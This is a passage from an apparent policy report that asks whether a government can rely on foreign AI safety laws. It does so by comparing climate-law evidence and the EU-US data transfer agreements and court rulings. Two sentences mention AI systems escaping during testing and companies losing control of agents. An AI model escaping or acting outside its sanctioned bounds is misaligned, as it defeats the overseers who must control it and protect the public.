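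The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in credibility than any other factor. The costs and benefits of cutting emissions made no statistically significant difference. Experts rated Europe's credibility exceptionally high.

That last finding fits poorly with the earlier formula, which gives great weight to what a company gains by breaking its promise. One possible explanation is that governments write their own pledges and seldom promise what they would find too hard to deliver. AI companies also write their own frameworks, but a safeguard that was easy to maintain when a company promised it can become very hard to maintain once a rival pulls ahead.

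Victor and colleagues also found that the countries with the boldest pledges were the most credible. This suggests that a demanding promise can still be credible, which should encourage a ministry that has seen legislators cut many strict clauses from AI bills. Part of the link may be a halo effect, because an expert who admires a government may rate both its ambition and its honesty highly.

The survey measured experts' beliefs rather than countries' later compliance, and those beliefs depend on who is in office. In Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, Lumkowsky attributed the poor American rating partly to the survey's timing, since it ended when Donald Trump's first term did. Dannenberg added that experts still seemed to see an American credibility problem. The experts' doubts were reasonable, because Trump returned to office in January 2025 and ordered the country out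 of the Paris Agreement for a second time.

### Whether climate laws cut emissions

Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, estimated the effect of climate laws on emissions, using data on 1,092 laws and 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. Their regression controlled for fixed differences between countries, trends common to all of them, income, the business cycle, the weather and the rule of law. The table gives the estimated cut in a country's annual emissions per unit of economic output for each law it passed.

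| Type of law and gas | First three years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| All laws, carbon dioxide | 0.78% | 1.79% |
| Acts of parliament, carbon dioxide | 1.22% | 2.49% |
| Executive orders, carbon dioxide | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| All laws, other greenhouse gases | No significant effect | 0.65% |

Eskander and Fankhauser estimate that climate laws together cut the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, or about 15%.

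In the countries with the highest scores for the rule of law, a new climate law cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 2.4% in the long run, compared with less than 0.3% in the countries with the lowest scores. This agrees with the experts' emphasis on institutions and suggests that the ministry should study who enforces a law at least as closely as its text.

Climate executive orders had weaker results than acts, which seems to count against the White House accord, since it is weaker than an executive order. The comparison applies less clearly to China's reliance on standards and regulations, because many of the climate orders were mainly aspirational. Their weak results are probably not very relevant to China's rule that a company needs approval before opening a chatbot to the public. They are more relevant to China's governance frameworks, which require nothing.

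Climate laws had the most effect on carbon dioxide, the gas they mainly address. Most of them deal with energy, its main source, and much less with farming, which produces a large share of the other greenhouse gases. An AI law that covers released models may similarly do little about models that escape during testing.

A regression of this kind cannot fully separate the effect of a law from the effect of the politics that produced it. If voters become worried about the climate, their government may pass a law and also cut emissions in ways the law doesn't require. Eskander and Fankhauser think the time lags and the variety of laws make a spurious result unlikely. The problem is harder to dismiss for AI, where the laws mostly followed what companies were already doing.

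The estimates also mostly leave out laws that governments undo, because the database keeps only the latest version of each law, and a repeal or amendment replaces the earlier entry. The ministry would therefore have to judge separately whether a law will survive.

### A framework law that held and two that did not

Climate framework laws set national targets and create institutions to pursue them. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to set a limit on emissions for each five-year period about 12 years in advance. An independent committee advises on the limits and reports on progress every year. Parliament tightened the 2050 target in 2019, from an 80% cut to net zero. The act remained in force after the governing party changed in 2010 and 2024. Britain met its first three limits, partly because a recession and a pandemic reduced emissions.

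Courts also enforced the act. In 2022 and 2024, campaign groups persuaded the High Court that the government's plans for meeting the limits did not satisfy the act. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can bring the equivalent case.

Canada's Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act of 2007 also looked binding but did not hold the government to its emissions target. Opposition parties passed it against the wishes of a minority government. It required ministers to plan how Canada would meet its target under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, but the government published plans that openly fell short. When an environmental group sued, the Federal Court held that judges could not enforce these duties. Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving the treaty and repealed the act in 2012. For five years, a foreign government that looked only at whether the act was in force would have been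 misled about Canada's compliance.

Australia's reversal came closer to harming a government that had relied on its law. Its Clean Energy Act put a price on carbon from July 2012. The next month, Australia and the European Commission announced that they would link their carbon markets, starting in July 2015. The opposition promised to repeal the carbon price, won the 2013 election and repealed it in July 2014. This was a year before the link was due to begin, so Europe lost a planned partner but did not yet depend on it.

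All three were ordinary statutes that a simple majority could repeal. GSDRC, a governance research service, cites a classic definition of commitment devices as arrangements that make policy slow and difficult to change. Britain's act met that definition mainly because both large parties supported it. That support has weakened, and in October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the act if they won power. The ministry should therefore ask how many votes it would take to repeal an AI law in California or Brussels, and whether the opposition there supports the law.

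Nobody appears to have measured how the Canadian or Australian repeal changed other governments' confidence. Averchenkova and Bassi (2015) scored the credibility of G20 climate pledges. An LSE summary of their work lists "no history of policy reversal" among eight signs of a credible pledge. The list is based on the assumption that reversals damage credibility and does not show by how much. The survey by Victor and colleagues came six years after Australia's repeal and had no earlier survey to compare with.

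### Why emissions are easier to rely on than AI safety

A foreign government can check another country's emissions fairly well from fuel and trade statistics, and has years to notice a broken promise. AI incidents are easier to hide. According to California, OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of the times it lost control of agents.

Partial success is also more useful in climate policy than in AI safety. If five countries promise the same emissions and one exceeds its limit by 10% while the others meet theirs, the total is only 2% too high. Now suppose that five companies each have a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and that each has a 90% chance of keeping its safeguards in place. If the chances are independent, there is about a 41% chance that at least one company fails. A law that raised each company's chance to 95% would reduce that risk to about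 23%. This would be a real improvement, and it would count as a success in an average like Eskander and Fankhauser's, but the ministry would still need to stockpile vaccines.

Misplaced trust also does less harm in climate policy than in AI safety. Victor argues in Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate* that credible pledges attract investment, which makes clean technology cheaper and further pledges easier. A country that built wind farms because it trusted its neighbours' pledges would still have the wind farms if they cheated, but a ministry that cancelled its hospital defences because it trusted an AI company would be left without them if the company broke its commitments.

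The climate evidence therefore supports the claim that laws can change behaviour, especially where institutions are strong. It is little help in estimating how often an AI law would prevent a rare disaster.

### Safe Harbor: promises that bound only the companies

The data-transfer agreements resemble SB 53 more closely, because they relied on companies' own promises. EU law generally forbids companies from sending personal data to a country that does not protect it adequately. If the European Commission decides a country's protection is adequate, companies can send data there freely. In 2000 it made such a decision for American companies that joined Safe Harbor, a scheme run by the US Department of Commerce.

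A company joined by sending the department a letter, signed by one of its officers, stating that it followed a set of privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but if a company claimed to follow the principles and didn't, the FTC could take action against it for deceiving the public.

By September 2013, 3,246 companies had certified themselves under Safe Harbor. The European Commission reported that year that a significant number did not fully comply. The FTC had brought only about ten cases, all since 2009. This is a discouraging precedent for SB 53, which depends on one public official to notice and punish false promises, although it covers far fewer companies and each attracts much more scrutiny.

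A legal challenge over American surveillance, rather than poor compliance, brought the scheme down. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected, including from internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that American law did not protect his data from those agencies. The regulator rejected the complaint because the Commission had already found the protection adequate. Schrems went to court, and the Irish judges referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

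In *Schrems* (2015), usually called Schrems I, the CJEU accepted that a country may let companies certify themselves, as long as it has effective means to detect violations and punish them in practice. It struck down the Commission's decision without examining the content of the privacy principles. It objected that the principles did not bind American public authorities, and that companies had to disregard them where they conflicted with national security requirements.

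The court found that the Commission had not identified any American rules limiting what the agencies could do with Europeans' data. Europeans also had no effective remedy. The FTC dealt with commercial disputes and could not hear a complaint about government surveillance.

### Privacy Shield and the missing remedy

The replacement, Privacy Shield, took effect in 2016 and kept self-certification. This time the American government gave more assurances about its own conduct, pointing to a presidential directive on surveillance and creating an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints.

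In Schrems' next case, *Case C-311/18* (2020), known as Schrems II, the CJEU found both offers insufficient. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which authorises surveillance of foreigners abroad, set no limits on that power and gave its targets no guarantees. The US government conceded that the directive did not give people rights they could enforce in court. The ombudsperson reported to the secretary of state and had no special protection from dismissal. The Commission's decision did not show that the ombudsperson could give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

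| Arrangement | In force | Limits on US surveillance | Remedy for Europeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000–2015 | None identified by the Commission | None |
| Privacy Shield | 2016–2020 | Presidential directive, not enforceable in court | Ombudsperson in the State Department |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since 2023 | Executive order of October 2022 | Review court in the Justice Department |

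### The third arrangement, up to December 2026

The Data Privacy Framework still relies on self-certification. President Biden's executive order of October 2022 tightened the rules on surveillance, and a regulation by the attorney general created the Data Protection Review Court. The court hears complaints from Europeans, and its decisions bind the intelligence agencies. The Commission approved the framework in July 2023.

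Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the Commission's decision. The General Court rejected the case on 3 September 2025, according to the CJEU press release *Protection des données* (2025). It considered the review court independent enough because only the attorney general can dismiss its judges, and only for good cause. It also held that bulk data collection does not need prior approval by an independent authority if a court can review it afterwards. It added that the Commission can suspend or repeal its decision if American law changes.

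The General Court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, when Biden was president. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, points out that the higher court had previously judged such decisions by the situation at the time of the challenge. The choice of date matters to anyone relying on a foreign law, because a law that was adequate three years ago may not be adequate now. Schrems I required the Commission to keep checking for that reason.

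Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The appeal notice, *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), lists four grounds. One claims that the dismissal rules do not make the judges independent, and another concerns the legal form of the body, which was created by the executive rather than by statute. In November, Nash (2025) warned in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that the framework remained politically fragile and exposed to changes in Washington.

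On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal by the president. The European Commission's 2023 decision had expressly relied on that protection. On 31 July, Talus (2026) wrote *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* on behalf of Europe's data protection regulators, asking the European Commission to assess whether the framework still worked.

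Schrems' campaign group, noyb, went further in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). It counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and argues that the whole structure has collapsed. It also says the review court depends on an executive order that Trump could change at any moment.

Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026), in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, reply that the FTC supervises companies and has never had any power over surveillance, the subject of both Schrems rulings. The Supreme Court limited what Congress may impose on the president but did not stop the executive from binding itself by regulation. Such a regulation protects the review court's judges, and the attorney general could repeal it only through a public, reasoned procedure.

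Their argument about the court ruling is persuasive, though the three had proposed this design themselves. It is less reassuring about a determined president, who can revoke an executive order with a signature. The weakness noyb identifies existed before *Slaughter* and still exists.

The framework was still in force in early December 2026. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported on 19 November that the framework had more than 3,700 participants and that Latombe was still waiting for a ruling. Schrems had said in August that a new challenge was being drafted. A Commission official said that the effect of *Slaughter* was under "ongoing assessment" but expressed confidence in the framework. Skadden (2026), in *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, considers it unlikely that the Commission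 will repeal its decision, but notes that the CJEU could still strike it down.

*Slaughter* also strengthens the case for a federal AI statute that leaves state enforcers in place. If Congress put a commission like the FTC in charge of AI safety, a president could dismiss commissioners who took action against a company the president favoured.

### Would the AI laws pass the same test?

If the ministry applied the CJEU's questions to SB 53, the law would do poorly on both of the points that led the court to invalidate Safe Harbor, because it does not restrain the federal government and foreigners cannot sue under it. A ministry that mainly fears terrorists can worry less about these gaps, because the US government fears terrorists too.

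The CJEU also applied a stricter standard than the ministry needs. It asked whether American law protected a fundamental right at a level "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, whereas the ministry only has to decide whether it is confident enough to spend its money elsewhere.

The EU's experience is more encouraging about what a foreign government can obtain. The United States offered no remedy in 2000, an official without clear powers in 2016, and a body with binding powers in 2022. It improved its offer after each defeat in court because thousands of companies wanted to keep moving data across the Atlantic. The EU has similar leverage over AI, but a small country does not. The United States and the EU were also allies who already shared intelligence and wanted an agreement. By contrast, the Commission has never made an adequacy decision for China.

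A body that approved an arrangement may be reluctant to withdraw it. The Commission approved all three arrangements. In 2013 it concluded that Safe Harbor could not continue in its existing form, but also that revoking it would hurt companies on both sides. The scheme was still running almost two years later, when the court ended it. A ministry that has saved money by relying on a foreign AI law would have a similar reason not to look too closely, so the review would be better done by an office that did not make the original decision.

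Data practices, like emissions, continue for years, which gives regulators time to study them. Even so, the crucial evidence in Schrems I came from a leak, 13 years after Safe Harbor began. The court ruled 27 months after Schrems first complained. This delay was tolerable for data because companies could often switch to Commission-approved standard contracts when the court struck down an arrangement. A government whose hospitals had lost their protection could not wait that long and might have no substitute ready.
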